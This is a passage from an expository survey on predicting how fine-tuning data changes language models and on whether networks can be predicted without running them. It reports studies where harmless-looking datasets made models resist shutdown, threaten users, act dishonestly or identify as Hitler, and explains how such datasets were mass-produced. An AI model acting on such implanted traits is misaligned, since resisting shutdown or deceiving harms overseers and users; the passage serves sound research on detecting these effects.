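Knowing how a dataset will change a model before training on it would be more useful. Persona vectors are one possible tool. Chen and colleagues (2025) made them by instructing a model to be evil or kind and taking the difference between the resulting hidden states. Projecting a training example's hidden state onto such a vector measures how far the example points towards the trait. Researchers have adapted such methods to screen data before fine-tuning.

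In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026), fine-tuning on examples of a trait raised the share of answers showing it from 4–34% to 89–100%. Applying the trait's persona vector during fine-tuning only partly suppressed the trait.

A related method produces an actual forecast. In *From Data to Behavior*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) predict a model's preferences without training it:

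1. They run the original model on the training examples and record the hidden state at the last token of each one.
2. They average these hidden states separately for each layer.
3. They ask the original model a test question, such as "What is your favourite animal?", and add the averages, multiplied by a number α, to its hidden states.
4. They sample ten answers to each version of the question and count how many name the animal they are interested in.

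The training examples looked harmless. People and language models had removed any that were visibly connected to the target. The table shows how often Qwen3-14B named each target.

| Target | Before fine-tuning | Forecast | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| United Kingdom | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

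The forecasts for pandas and the United Kingdom were close. For Reagan, the method predicted only a small part of the increase, and for New York City it wrongly predicted a rise instead of a collapse. Wang, Xu and colleagues compared it with a keyword search and with GPT-4o's reading of the data, which both forecast 0% for every target. Adding random numbers to the hidden states gave at most 1.7%. These baselines are easy to beat. Forecasting no change would have missed by an average of 46 percentage points, compared with 40.5 for their method.

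They also tried values of α between 0 and 8 and reported the best result, whereas a developer would have to choose α without knowing the outcome. Each forecast took about 450 seconds on one GPU, compared with 1,700 to 2,500 seconds for fine-tuning. But the method's forecasts did not distinguish insecure code from secure code. It forecast unsafe responses to 44.9% of attack prompts after training on insecure code and 45.1% after training on secure code. The true rates were 45.4% and 47.9%, so training on secure code did slightly more harm on this test.

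### Forecasts for particular questions

A dataset's effect varies by question, and this variation is easier to forecast. Li, Dai and colleagues collected 822 questions from real chatbot users that a model could plausibly answer in a harmful way. Before fine-tuning, they measured how far the hidden state for each question was from the average hidden state for the training prompts. Afterwards, they had GPT-5.4 score the fine-tuned models' answers for harm. Questions closer to the training data tended to get more harmful answers. Over 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average rank correlation between distance and harm was −0.73, compared with −0.07 for the original models. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also found that hidden states from before fine-tuning could be used to predict how aligned the answers to particular questions would be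 afterwards.

The figure of −0.73 somewhat overstates how well the distance predicts harm scores. It comes from the layer that worked best for each model, and from averages over groups of up to 20 questions, which hide much of the variation between single questions. The distance also failed to predict the sometimes large changes in harm score when the researchers added random tokens to a question or paraphrased it. A direction fitted to the harm scores did better, with correlations between 0.33 and 0.75, but fitting it required a model that was already misaligned.

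More importantly, the distance does not depend on the answers in the training data. A dataset with the same medical questions but good advice would give the same distances. The method can therefore predict where misalignment would appear, but not whether the data will cause it.

Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, used behaviour instead of hidden states. They fine-tuned five models on unsafe medical advice, for example, and compared the rate of unsafe answers to new medical questions, p_in, with the rate on another subject such as do-it-yourself repairs, p_out. Over many training settings, the two rates approximately followed

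Φ⁻¹(p_out) = α + β·Φ⁻¹(p_in)

where Φ⁻¹ converts a rate into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A rate of 50% becomes 0 and a rate of 84% becomes 1. If α is −0.5 and β is 0.5, a model that gives unsafe answers to 50% of medical questions should do so for about 31% of repair questions. If the medical rate rises to 84%, the repair rate should rise to 50%.

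When the line was fitted to four models and tested on the fifth, the median R² was 0.67 for unsafe advice and 0.94 for sycophancy. The relationship therefore carries over fairly well to models not used to fit it, though not to all of them. For one pair of subjects, the slope was 0.16 for OLMo-3-7B and between 0.39 and 0.66 for the other four. Making the line flatter may be a way to limit the damage. Changing the learning rate or the length of training mostly moved models along the line, which reduced the spread of unsafe behaviour only by reducing what they learned. Training only the last three layers made the line flatter than training only the first three (a slope of 0.37 instead of 0.63 for medicine and repairs), but this did not work for sycophancy.

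To use the line, a developer has to fine-tune the model and measure the first rate. She also has to decide in advance to measure unsafe advice.

### Side effects outside the usual tests

Some of the most worrying side effects come from training data that looks harmless. In a 2026 interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi of the 80,000 Hours Podcast, Owain Evans, one of Betley's co-authors, described training a model on preferences, such as a favourite composer, that matched Adolf Hitler's. After training, the model identified itself as Hitler. According to the podcast's summary, the data would have passed even a very thorough safety audit.

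Researchers had only a few dozen examples of surprising behaviour after narrow fine-tuning until Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues automated the search in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026). They chose eight target behaviours, including resisting shutdown, acting distressed and threatening the user. Programs then proposed small datasets of about 150 questions and answers, fine-tuned a small Qwen model on each, and kept the datasets that looked ordinary but produced a target behaviour. The search yielded 6,575 datasets. One consists of everyday questions unrelated to distress, but the model trained on it apologises repeatedly when criticised.

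The researchers then asked machine learning researchers to read some of the datasets and predict which of the eight behaviours each would cause. Excluding people who failed an attention check left 168 predictions from 21 participants. Many datasets caused several behaviours, so a random guess would be right half the time. The participants were right 63% of the time, and GPT-5.6 Sol, a frontier model, was right 86%.

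The model's lead over the human experts is partly due to one answer. When it didn't name the behaviour that the dataset was designed to produce, it usually named resisting shutdown, which 67% of the datasets caused. Someone who gave that answer every time, without reading the datasets, would have done about as well as the experts. But the model did name the designed behaviour in 57% of cases, compared with 21% for the experts and 12.5% for random guessing. It had the same datasets as the experts, so at least some of what surprised them was unexplained rather than inherently unpredictable.

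Accuracy might be higher on ordinary data, because the search favoured datasets whose effects language models had failed to predict. But choosing from a list of eight behaviours is much easier than thinking of the right one. Ye and colleagues also had a language model read each dataset and list four possible side effects without seeing the options. For 19% of the datasets, none of its suggestions matched the target behaviour at all. Even when a suggestion matched, it predicted only the behaviour the researchers had chosen to test, and the fine-tuned model may have changed in other ways that they did not test.

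This also happens outside the laboratory. According to Ye and colleagues, a dataset of business skills that Anthropic used to train Claude Opus 4.7 made the model more dishonest. Anthropic discovered this only after deployment, and then used the finding to improve the training of the next version.

Most of the side effects come from the data rather than from one particular model, since 72% of the datasets also produced the target behaviour in all five other models that Ye and colleagues tried. The figure was 84% for datasets whose effects the language models had predicted, but only 53% for those whose effects every language model had failed to pick from the list. For some datasets, the effect did not reappear even when the researchers fine-tuned the same model again. Reading the data more carefully may not be enough to forecast these effects, because they seem to depend partly on the model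 and on random choices in training.

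## Whether a network can be predicted without running it

The most reliable way to find out how a dataset will affect a model is still to train the model on it. Some researchers think this will never change, because they believe no method can predict what a network will do using much less computation than running it. If they are right, anyone with less computing power than the network uses cannot fully predict its behaviour, however good their explanations are.

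### Processes without a shortcut

Cellular automata are the simplest examples. An elementary cellular automaton is a row of black and white cells, with a rule that determines each cell's next colour from its current colour and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can have eight combinations of colours, and a rule assigns black or white to each combination, so there are 2^8 = 256 rules, numbered 0 to 255.

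Under rule 128, a cell is black at the next step only if it and both its neighbours are black now. Suppose we want to know the colour of one cell after 1,000 steps. Its colour depends on three cells one step earlier, five cells two steps earlier, and so on, so a simulation has to work out 1 + 3 + 5 + … + 1,999 = 1,000,000 colours. But a stretch of black cells loses one cell at each end at every step, so we only need to check whether the cell and the 1,000 cells on each side of it, 2,001 in total, were all black at the start.

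Rule 30 is just as short. To apply it, check whether the left neighbour is black, then whether at least one of the other two cells is black. The cell becomes black if exactly one of these is true. From a single black cell, the first four steps give:

```
....#....
...###...
..##..#..
.##.####.
##..#...#
```

The column under the first cell looks random for as far as anyone has computed it. No one has found a shortcut for rule 30 like the one for rule 128, or proved that a shortcut is impossible. A process is *computationally irreducible* if no method of finding its outcome takes much less computation than running it, and rule 30 is the best-known candidate.

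### Solutions that happen to work

In *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?* (2024), Stephen Wolfram applied this idea, which he had introduced in the 1980s, to machine learning. He built simple learning systems out of cellular automata. In one, each cell follows either rule 4 or rule 146, and the choice can vary by cell and by step. These choices correspond to a network's weights. Wolfram wanted a pattern that started from one black cell and survived for exactly 50 steps. A program changed one choice at a time at random and kept the change unless it made the result worse.

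The program succeeded, and different random changes led to different solutions. A person can easily construct a simple solution by putting a single cell with the second rule in the right place, but the program normally didn't find it. Most of its solutions were complicated patterns that happened to die out at the right moment. Wolfram concludes that training picks out complicated computations that happen to give the right results, rather than building mechanisms, so there will be no general explanation of what a trained system does. He also argues that if we want to guarantee in advance what a system will do, we have to make it reducible, and then it can't use the full power of computation.

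His evidence is mostly that the solutions look complicated, and he did not prove that any of them lacks a shortcut. The target also had no pattern for the program to learn, since nothing distinguishes 50 steps from 49 or 51 except the number. Tasks such as comparing prices or matching brackets do have a pattern, and some networks learn simple rules for them.

Wolfram himself says that every irreducible system contains pockets of reducibility, which are aspects of its behaviour that can be predicted without running it step by step. The smooth training curves of large networks may be one such pocket. He doubts whether the predictable aspects will be the ones we want to know about.

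Irreducibility would be a mild obstacle to finding out how a chatbot answers a single prompt, since anyone with a copy can run it. The lack of a shortcut would matter much more for questions about many inputs at once, such as whether any prompt will make the chatbot insult a customer.

### A theory as long as the list of weights

Worden (2026), in *AI and World Models*, argues that nobody can deduce anything about how a large neural network will behave across a whole set of inputs. Engineers trust a device, he says, because they have a theory of it that is simple enough to predict its behaviour in cases they haven't tested. In his view, a theory of a neural network would be a list of billions of weights, and the only way to use that list is to run the network on each input.

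His analogy is a program that multiplies by looking up the answer in a huge table of unknown origin. He writes that if the program passes 120 tests, we know only that it works in those 120 cases.

If the tests were a random sample, we can also put a limit on the table's error rate without a theory of the table. A table with errors in more than 2.5% of its entries would pass 120 random tests less than 5% of the time, so we can be 95% confident that its error rate is no higher than 2.5%. This limit applies to later questions only if they come from the same source as the tests, and it doesn't rule out errors, so Worden's worry about unusual inputs remains.

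The length of the list also doesn't rule out a shorter description. A table of the products of all pairs of whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 has a million entries, but one line describes it. Finding out whether a particular network has a shorter description requires experiments.

Worden supports his argument with the claim that an arbitrarily small change in the input might completely change the output. For a network's scores, this is wrong. Consider a small network with two inputs:

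f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(3x₁ + 4x₂) − 2·ReLU(x₁)

ReLU, a very common component of neural networks, leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero, so it never enlarges a change in its input. In a small network that adds two ReLU terms, the weights might be small enough that changing each input by at most 0.01 changes the first term by at most 0.07 and the second by at most 0.02. The output then changes by at most 0.09. We can prove this for infinitely many inputs from the weights alone, without running the network. In a deep network, such simple bounds usually grow with every layer until they are too loose to be useful. Even with a tight bound, a tiny change in two nearly equal scores can change which token a language model picks.

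Better methods exist for small networks. In *Reluplex* (2017), Guy Katz and colleagues proved general properties of networks with 300 hidden units each, designed to keep aircraft from colliding. Nobody can currently do this for the behaviour of a large language model. Worden argues that no future engineer could either, but the number of weights alone does not establish that.

### Training runs that magnify small differences

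Even if a finished network can be analysed, the process that produces it might be irreducible. Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, treat training as a dynamical system, like the weather. The weights are its state, the update formula determines how the state changes, and the training data are its environment. They identify three properties that make such systems hard to understand:

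- **Sensitivity to the starting point.** A ball on the ridge of a roof can roll down either side after a tiny push, and small differences in the starting weights can grow in a similar way.
- **Feedback.** Each correction depends on the current weights and changes the weights on which the next correction depends.
- **Sensitivity to context.** The same procedure takes a different path with different training data.

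Stein and Raidl argue that removing these properties would fundamentally change how networks learn, so some of the opacity "may hence be irreducible".

Summers and Dinneen's one-bit experiment is strong evidence for the first property, sensitivity. But sensitivity at one level doesn't imply sensitivity at another. Jordan's networks made different mistakes but were almost equally accurate overall. Stein and Raidl count both the exact weights and coarser features, such as the speed of training, as things we might fail to understand. Their argument is convincing for the exact weights but much weaker for the coarser features.

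### Questions that no program can always answer

Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, may seem to settle whether a network can be predicted without running it. The theorem concerns properties of a program's behaviour rather than its code. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no checking program can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property.

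For example, suppose we had a checker program that could determine whether any given program ever prints an insult. For any program P, we could write a new program that runs P with its output hidden, then prints an insult when P finishes. Using the checker on the new program would therefore show whether P ever finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine this for every P, so the checker cannot exist.

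Rice's theorem rules out a method that works for all programs, but it doesn't prevent anyone from analysing a particular program. For example, a program whose only instruction is to print "hello" will obviously never print an insult. Like the diagonal argument about false statements, the theorem shows that every method fails in some cases, but not how often.

It also does not apply directly to a neural network with limited inputs and outputs. A network with a fixed number of layers always finishes, and the number of possible prompts is finite, so a checker could in principle run a language model on every prompt and examine every possible answer up to the permitted length. But even for prompts of 20 tokens, a computer testing a billion billion per second would need about 2 × 10^58 times the age of the universe to test them all.

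The question is therefore decidable, but trying every case would take far too long. How much time a better method could save depends on the network. Katz and colleagues proved that checking whether a ReLU network can produce a forbidden output is NP-complete, so every known general method takes time that grows exponentially with the size of the network in the worst case. The aircraft networks were far easier to check than the worst case, but other trained networks may not be.

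An agent that could run forever and store unlimited notes would fall under Rice's theorem like any other program. Real agents have limited time and memory, so the obstacle to predicting them, too, is the amount of computation required.

### Predicting blocks instead of cells

The main reply to these arguments is that we rarely need every detail. In *Computational Irreducibility and the Predictability of Complex Physical Systems* (2004), the physicists Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld showed that a cellular automaton with no known shortcut can still be predictable at a coarser level. They grouped the cells into blocks of N and gave each block a single colour. Then they looked for a second rule such that applying it once to the blocks gives the same result as running the original rule for N steps and colouring the blocks afterwards.

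Rule 146, one of the two rules in Wolfram's learning system, is an example. A cell becomes black if it and both its neighbours are black, or if it is white and exactly one neighbour is black. Most starting rows produce a random-looking pattern. One can group the cells in threes and call a block black only if all three of its cells are black.

Three adjacent cells can all be black after a step only if they and the cells on either side were all black before it. If the middle cell had been white, it would have needed exactly one black neighbour to turn black, but that neighbour could have stayed black only if the middle cell had been black too. So the middle cell was black. To stay black, it needed both its neighbours to be black, and they in turn needed black cells on their other sides.

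Three black cells therefore require nine black cells three steps earlier. A block will be black after three steps exactly if it and both neighbouring blocks are black now, which is rule 128 applied to blocks. The shortcut for rule 128 therefore also works for rule 146. To find out whether a block will be black after 3,000 steps, one can check 2,001 blocks instead of computing about nine million cells.

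However, this shortcut predicts something rather uninteresting. In a random row, all-black blocks die out almost at once, so the coarse picture soon turns white while the cells underneath keep changing. Wolfram raised this problem about pockets of reducibility. Israeli and Goldenfeld found coarse versions of 240 of the 256 rules, including rule 110, which can carry out any computation, but they found none for rule 30 with the block sizes they could search.

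### A mechanics of learning

Coarse descriptions of neural networks are useful only if they include something people want to know. Simon and colleagues look for such descriptions of training, and call their programme *learning mechanics*. They compare it with the physics of gases, which predicts pressure without following each molecule.

Some simplified networks have exact solutions. Consider a network with one input, two weights in a row and no ReLU, so that its output is w₂w₁x, and train it to multiply by s. If the weights start out equal and positive and the steps are small, their product p grows at a rate of 2p(s − p). Growth is slow while p is small, then speeds up, then slows down again as p approaches s. The product is halfway to s at time

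t = ln(s/p₀ − 1) / (2s)

where p₀ is its starting value and t is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. With p₀ = 0.001, this happens at t = 1.04 if s is 4, and at t = 3.45 if s is 1. Larger networks without ReLU can learn several such associations, the strongest first, each after its own delay. With suitable starting weights and data, the mathematics gives the time of each sudden improvement before anyone trains the network.

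Other results describe networks of infinite width, where only the distribution of neurons matters. How much the starting weights shrink as the width grows determines which of two limits applies. In the "lazy" limit, the weights barely move, training becomes a linear problem, and theorists can calculate the average error on new data. But the hidden values do not adapt to the data in this limit, as they do in real networks. They do adapt in the "rich" limit, which makes the mathematics harder.

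Theory has also explained some regularities that researchers first found by experiment. One concerns *sharpness*, a measure of how strongly the loss curves in its most curved direction. For the simple loss λw²/2, where λ is the sharpness, gradient descent multiplies w by (1 − ηλ) at each step. With a learning rate η of 0.1, each step multiplies w by −0.9 if the sharpness is 19, which brings w closer to the minimum at 0, and by −1.1 if the sharpness is 21, which takes w further away. The boundary between these outcomes is a sharpness of 2/η, here 20. When researchers train ordinary networks on all the data at every step, the sharpness typically rises to about 2/η and stays there. They can therefore forecast the sharpness from the learning rate, even though a real network's loss is far more complicated than λw²/2.

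The most useful results so far concern how to choose the learning rate. In a standard set-up, the best learning rate falls as a network becomes wider, so developers can't copy it from a small model to a large one. Theorists worked out how the starting weights and learning rates of different layers should change with width so that the network keeps adapting its hidden values. With these changes, the best learning rate hardly varies with width, so developers can find it on a small model and use it for a large one. Simon and colleagues say the theory does not fully explain why this works so well, because it describes networks as their width approaches infinity, and real models are far from that limit.

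Networks of different designs can also behave alike. Simon and colleagues describe image generators with different architectures that produced nearly identical pictures when they started from the same random noise. It is unclear how widely such similarities extend, and some depend on how researchers measure similarity.

Some critics object that researchers have looked for a theory for decades without success. Simon and colleagues reply that the successful networks are recent, that experiments on them are inexpensive, and that other sciences also took decades. They largely concede a second objection, that the networks theorists understand are primitive compared with language models. They expect building up to language models to be "a heavy lift" that takes considerable time, and for now they hope for theories of separate parts, such as the learning rate. There is still no general way to derive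 even the exponents of scaling laws from the data and the architecture.

They also accept that most people care about a model's high-level behaviour, which is furthest from their equations, and they expect mechanistic interpretability to connect the two. Nguyen is more reserved about the regularities known so far. He notes that they usually hold only in closely related settings, whereas the law of gravity applies both to falling objects on Earth and to the Moon.

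### Calculating an average from the weights

Learning mechanics mostly concerns training. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) instead start with a particular set of weights and estimate the network's average output. They work at the Alignment Research Center, which studies the theory of AI safety. The usual method, sampling, runs the network on many random inputs and averages the outputs.

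The small network f(x₁, x₂) above has one hidden layer, and its average output can be calculated exactly. Suppose the two inputs are independent draws from a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

1. The first hidden unit receives 3x₁ + 4x₂. This also follows a bell curve around 0, with a variance of 3² + 4² = 25 and so a standard deviation of 5. The second receives x₁, with a standard deviation of 1.
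2. ReLU turns the negative half of each curve into zeros. For a standard deviation of σ, the average is then σ/√(2π), or about 0.399σ. This gives 1.995 for the first unit and 0.399 for the second.
3. The average output is 1.995 − 2 × 0.399 = 1.197.

Individual outputs have a standard deviation of about 2.5, so the average of N samples has a standard error of about 2.5/√N. Reducing this error to 0.01 would take about 63,000 runs of the network, whereas the calculation takes a few multiplications and no runs.

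With more layers, the calculation is no longer exact, because the values that leave the first layer do not follow a bell curve. Wu and colleagues approximately track the distribution of these values from layer to layer using *cumulants*, numbers that describe a distribution's shape. The first-order cumulants are the averages, the second-order ones are the variances and covariances, and the higher ones measure departures from a bell curve. The user chooses the highest order, K. Multiplying by the weights changes the cumulants in a simple way, but the method has to approximate the effect of ReLU with the first few terms of a series.

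The approximation improves with width, because the sum of many small, nearly unrelated contributions approximately follows a bell curve. For a network of width n, the average squared error falls in proportion to 1/n^K. Wu and colleagues proved that, for random weights and a fixed number of layers, the best version of their method reaches a small squared error ε² in time proportional to n/ε². Sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε². The proof covers polynomial activation functions, but the method also worked with ReLU in experiments.

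In random networks of width 256, the method was about 1,000 times as efficient as sampling when the network had two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times as efficient when it had four. With eight layers, it did worse than sampling once K reached 4. These figures are based on arithmetic operations, but the current software spends most of its running time on other work.

The method did especially well on rare events. Wu and colleagues changed the networks so that the average output was the probability of a value above 3. The method had a relative error of less than 30% for events with a probability of about one in 570,000, using about as much computing as 5,695 samples require. A sample of 5,695 inputs has about a 1% chance of including one such event. A rare but disastrous failure might likewise never occur in an ordinary test.

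For these networks, Worden's claim that the weights are only useful for running the network is false. But Wu and colleagues predict an average over inputs drawn from a bell curve, not a particular output, and their guarantees hold only for random weights. When they used the estimates to train a small network to imitate a random one, the small network learned slightly less efficiently than with ordinary training, perhaps because its weights were no longer random. A language model also has trained weights, and nobody has a formula for the distribution of its prompts.

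### Explanations too long for people to read

Training selects weights that work together, so an estimator that treats them as random will miss part of what they do. Wu and colleagues suggest separating the weights into a structured part and a random part. The estimator would then need an explanation of the structured part.

The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes such an explanation as a text in a formal language, which could be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to people. An algorithm would read it and calculate the estimate. According to a comment on *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the hope is that a network with a trillion parameters would have a single explanation of roughly the same size, which would help answer many questions about the network.

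Demichelis (2024), in *What Is It That You Don't Understand?*, objects to explanations of this size, arguing that an explanation must contain less information than the model. He cites Jorge Luis Borges's story about a map as large as the empire it represents, which later generations found useless. This objection is reasonable for explanations that people have to read. An algorithm could still use a full-size explanation if consulting it took less computation than running the network on millions of inputs.

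Researchers at the Alignment Research Center conjecture that whatever we can estimate about a neural network by running it on sampled inputs, we can estimate at least as well by reasoning from its structure, given the history of how training selected its weights. Wu and colleagues call the conjecture bold. It implies, for example, that we could estimate how often one chess network beats another without having them play.

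In a related conjecture, the mathematician Timothy Gowers proposed informally that if something in mathematics looks like an outrageous coincidence, there is a reason for it. The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* turns this into a precise statement about reversible circuits, which scramble a string of bits, but the input can always be recovered from the output.

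A circuit that scrambles 30 bits has 2^20, or about a million, possible inputs whose last ten bits are all 0. If its outputs were random, each of these inputs would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of giving an output that also ends in ten 0s, so we would expect about 1,024 such cases. The chance of there being none is roughly 10^−445. A circuit with no such case would therefore be very surprising, but checking directly that there are none takes about a million runs, and that number doubles with each additional input bit that can vary.

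The *no-coincidence conjecture* is that every circuit with this property has a reasonably short explanation that a fast checking program would accept. The program must also reject every proposed explanation for at least 99% of random circuits, so it can't simply accept everything. This standard is less demanding than proof, because the program may be wrong about a few random circuits. Nobody has proved the conjecture, and even if it is true, finding an explanation might take far too long.

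Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, propose random neural networks as another test case. Recognising a coincidence requires knowing what a network would do by chance, which is easiest if its outputs are nearly independent of one another. They prove that wide random networks have this property exactly when the activation function is nonlinear and averages zero over inputs that follow a standard bell curve. ReLU fails this condition because it averages 0.399, but subtracting 0.399 from its output corrects this.

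## What evidence would separate irreducible from unexplained

Nobody knows whether trained networks in general have explanations or shortcuts that would make them predictable. But researchers can often at least partly test the narrower claim that one particular network is unpredictable in a specific way.

### Successful and failed forecasts

One predictor can refute a claim of irreducible unpredictability if it reliably beats the claimed limit using only the stated information and budget. Suppose a tester is studying the model that answers "heads" or "tails" depending on whether the prompt has an even or odd number of letters, and claims that nobody who has only the prompts can predict its answers with better than 50% accuracy. If someone then correctly forecasts the next 20 answers, the tester is almost certainly wrong, because guessing would succeed only about once in a million attempts.

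Failed forecasts are much weaker evidence. If a hundred people study the record of prompts and answers and find no pattern, the next person may still find one by counting the letters. The failures make a simple pattern less likely, especially if people have tried many kinds of rule, but they can't exclude one.

A successful prediction also refutes the claim of irreducibility only for predictors with the same information and resources. Huang and colleagues predicted errors from values inside the network, but this doesn't show that a user with only the prompt could have done so.

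Proving that uncertainty is irreducible requires a lower bound on the score and a check that the bound's premises hold for the system in question. This is possible for the coin-tossing model, because anyone with the weights can calculate the two probabilities, and the seed is unrelated to anything else the predictor knows.

The arguments about chatbots seldom show whether unpredictable behaviour is irreducible or only unexplained. Outsiders can rarely measure a commercial model's singleton rate, and the singleton bound sets a minimum error rate without limiting how well someone can forecast the errors. The NP-completeness proof for ReLU networks sets no minimum on the computation needed for any particular trained network.

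### Six tests

Researchers who disagree about whether a behaviour is irreducible could proceed as follows:

1. Fix the numerics and record the seeds. Otherwise rounding differences, which engineers can remove, may look like unpredictability in the model.
2. State what the predictor knows and how much computing she may use. Without this, both sides can be right about different predictors.
3. Write down the forecasts before looking at the results, and score them on cases that played no part in building the predictor. Someone who tries several settings and reports the best one has not made a forecast.
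4. Compare the predictor with one that sees only inputs and outputs. An elaborate method that reads a network's internal values may have learned only which type of task has the most errors.
5. Intervene on the proposed cause. A good forecast doesn't establish what causes the behaviour, as Li and colleagues' ablations of attention heads showed.
6. Add information step by step and measure how much uncertainty remains. If it keeps falling, at least some of the earlier uncertainty was only unexplained. If it stops falling, the rest may be irreducible, or the researchers may have added the wrong information.

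### An uncertainty budget

In a made-up example of the last step, a model answers 1,000 questions, drawing its tokens at random as usual, and gets 30% of them wrong.

If an answer is wrong with probability q, the uncertainty about it, in bits, is

H(q) = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q)

A fair coin toss has an uncertainty of 1 bit, and a certain outcome has 0. If a forecaster's penalty is −log₂ of the probability she gave to what happened, her average penalty equals this uncertainty when she gives the right probability. Someone who knows only the error rate has an uncertainty of H(0.3) = 0.88 bits per question.

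A second predictor reads the prompts and notices that the model gets long questions wrong more often. Its error rate is 10% on the 600 short questions and 60% on the 400 long ones, so her uncertainty is 0.6 × H(0.1) + 0.4 × H(0.6) = 0.67 bits per question.

A third predictor also uses a value from inside the network. It divides the long questions into 200 that the model gets wrong 90% of the time and 200 that it gets wrong 30% of the time. This leaves 0.6 × H(0.1) + 0.2 × H(0.9) + 0.2 × H(0.3) = 0.55 bits of uncertainty per question.

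To find out how much of the rest comes from the random draws, researchers run every question 100 times with different seeds and grade all the answers. The model gets 600 questions right every time, gets 200 wrong every time, and is wrong about half the time on the other 200. Someone who knew this would be certain about 800 questions and have 1 bit of uncertainty about each of the other 200, an average of 0.20 bits per question.

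| What the predictor knows | Uncertainty left (bits) | Removed by this step (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Overall error rate | 0.88 | |
| Also the prompt | 0.67 | 0.21 |
| Also a value inside the network | 0.55 | 0.12 |
| How often the model gets each question wrong | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| Also the seed, with a graded rerun | 0 | 0.20 |

With the first two improvements, the predictors removed a total of 0.33 bits of uncertainty that had only been unexplained. The last 0.20 bits are irreducible for anyone without the seed, however much computing power they have.

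The remaining 0.35 bits could be irreducible or only unexplained. The researchers removed them by running the model 100 times on each question and checking its answers against the correct ones. Someone with less computing power, or without the correct answers, might not be able to do as well. If she can only compare the model's answers with one another, the 200 questions it always gets wrong may look just like the 600 it always gets right. Showing which explanation holds for her would require finding a better prediction method that uses only her resources, or proving that none exists.

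The estimated floor also depends on the number of runs. With two runs per question, half of the 200 uncertain questions would give the same result twice and look certain, so the estimate would be about 0.10 bits instead of 0.20. With ten runs it would be about 0.18. Too few runs make the behaviour look more explainable than it is. If each answer is a single token, researchers can avoid this problem by reading the probabilities directly from the network.

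Researchers can copy a network exactly, give every copy the same prompt and change only the seed. With an agent, they would also have to record the web pages and databases it used and supply the same ones in every run. Few other subjects allow this kind of measurement. A doctor can't rerun a patient's illness a hundred times from the first day, so if two patients with identical records have different outcomes, the doctor can't tell whether the cause was chance or something missing from the records.

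### Explanations that also fit random networks

The budget attributes 0.12 bits to a value inside the network. But that value might only carry information from the prompt, such as an unusual word, that a better analysis of the prompt could also have used. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a way to check.

The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found parts of its brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures. The analysis tested many small regions separately without correcting for the number of tests. Testing 1,000 regions at the usual 5% threshold produces 50 false alarms on average when no region is responding.

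Similarly, a method for explaining networks can produce an explanation even for a network with random weights, which has learned nothing. Researchers have reported such results for probes, sparse autoencoders and methods that search a network for the parts that carry out a task.

The remedy is to apply the same method to a number B of random networks with the same architecture. The p-value is then

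p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

If the trained network scores higher than all of 100 random ones, p is 1/101, or about 0.01.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports this test for BERT, using probes that predict from the model's hidden states whether a film review is positive. Probes on every layer did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 random networks, though their advantage over the random networks tended to grow in the later layers. When the probes instead predicted each word's part of speech, only those on the middle layers did significantly better than probes on the random networks.

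Random networks do so well because random layers scramble the information in a text without destroying all of it. If reviews that contain "awful" are usually negative, a probe can often find traces of that word afterwards. The probe's accuracy is therefore poor evidence that the trained network computes sentiment or grammar, though it may still do so.

A third experiment was more favourable to the trained network. Probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from hidden states in a small Pythia model. The word vectors fed into the first layer accounted for about 45% of the variation. Random layers reduced this figure to about 38%, while the trained layers raised it slightly. By the last layers, the trained network was clearly ahead of the random ones, so it had learned something about geography beyond what the word vectors contained.

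A probe that works equally well on random networks may still predict well, but its forecasts rely on the prompt. If probes of random copies of the imaginary model also removed 0.12 bits, that reduction would belong in the row for the prompt. The total uncertainty would not change, but the claim that the model's internal workings explain some of it would lose its support.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this comparison a low bar. An explanation that passes it describes something training put into the network, but other explanations may fit equally well.

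### Choosing an intervention that can tell explanations apart

Changing a network's internal values can rule out some of these rival explanations. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, divide mechanistic interpretability methods into those that only observe a network and those that alter it to study causes. But altering a network can give misleading results if the network has two ways of doing the same thing.

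*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example. The input is 0 or 1. Two internal units, A and B, each copy it, and the output is 1 if at least one of them is 1, so the output always equals the input. A researcher who switches off B by setting it to 0 finds that the output is still correct, and may conclude that A alone produces it. Another researcher who switches off A can conclude the same about B. Preferring the simpler explanation doesn't help to choose between them, because the two are equally simple.

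If the researcher instead sets A to 1 when the input is 0, the output becomes 1, which could not happen if only B mattered. Doing the same to B rules out the explanation that only A matters, so the only explanation left is that the network uses both.

The intervention that will separate the explanations is easy to identify here. In a large network, backup routes may operate only in some contexts, and finding the right intervention is an unsolved problem. The paper therefore recommends that researchers report every explanation their tests have not ruled out, along with how accurately the best one predicts the network's behaviour. This is another form of underspecification, in which several explanations fit one network rather than several networks fitting the same data.

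### Changes that another run would also produce

Random networks are a less suitable comparison for claims about what fine-tuning changed. A fine-tuned model differs from the original partly because of what it learned and partly because of the seed. Chen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry*, separated the two by repeating the fine-tuning with new seeds.

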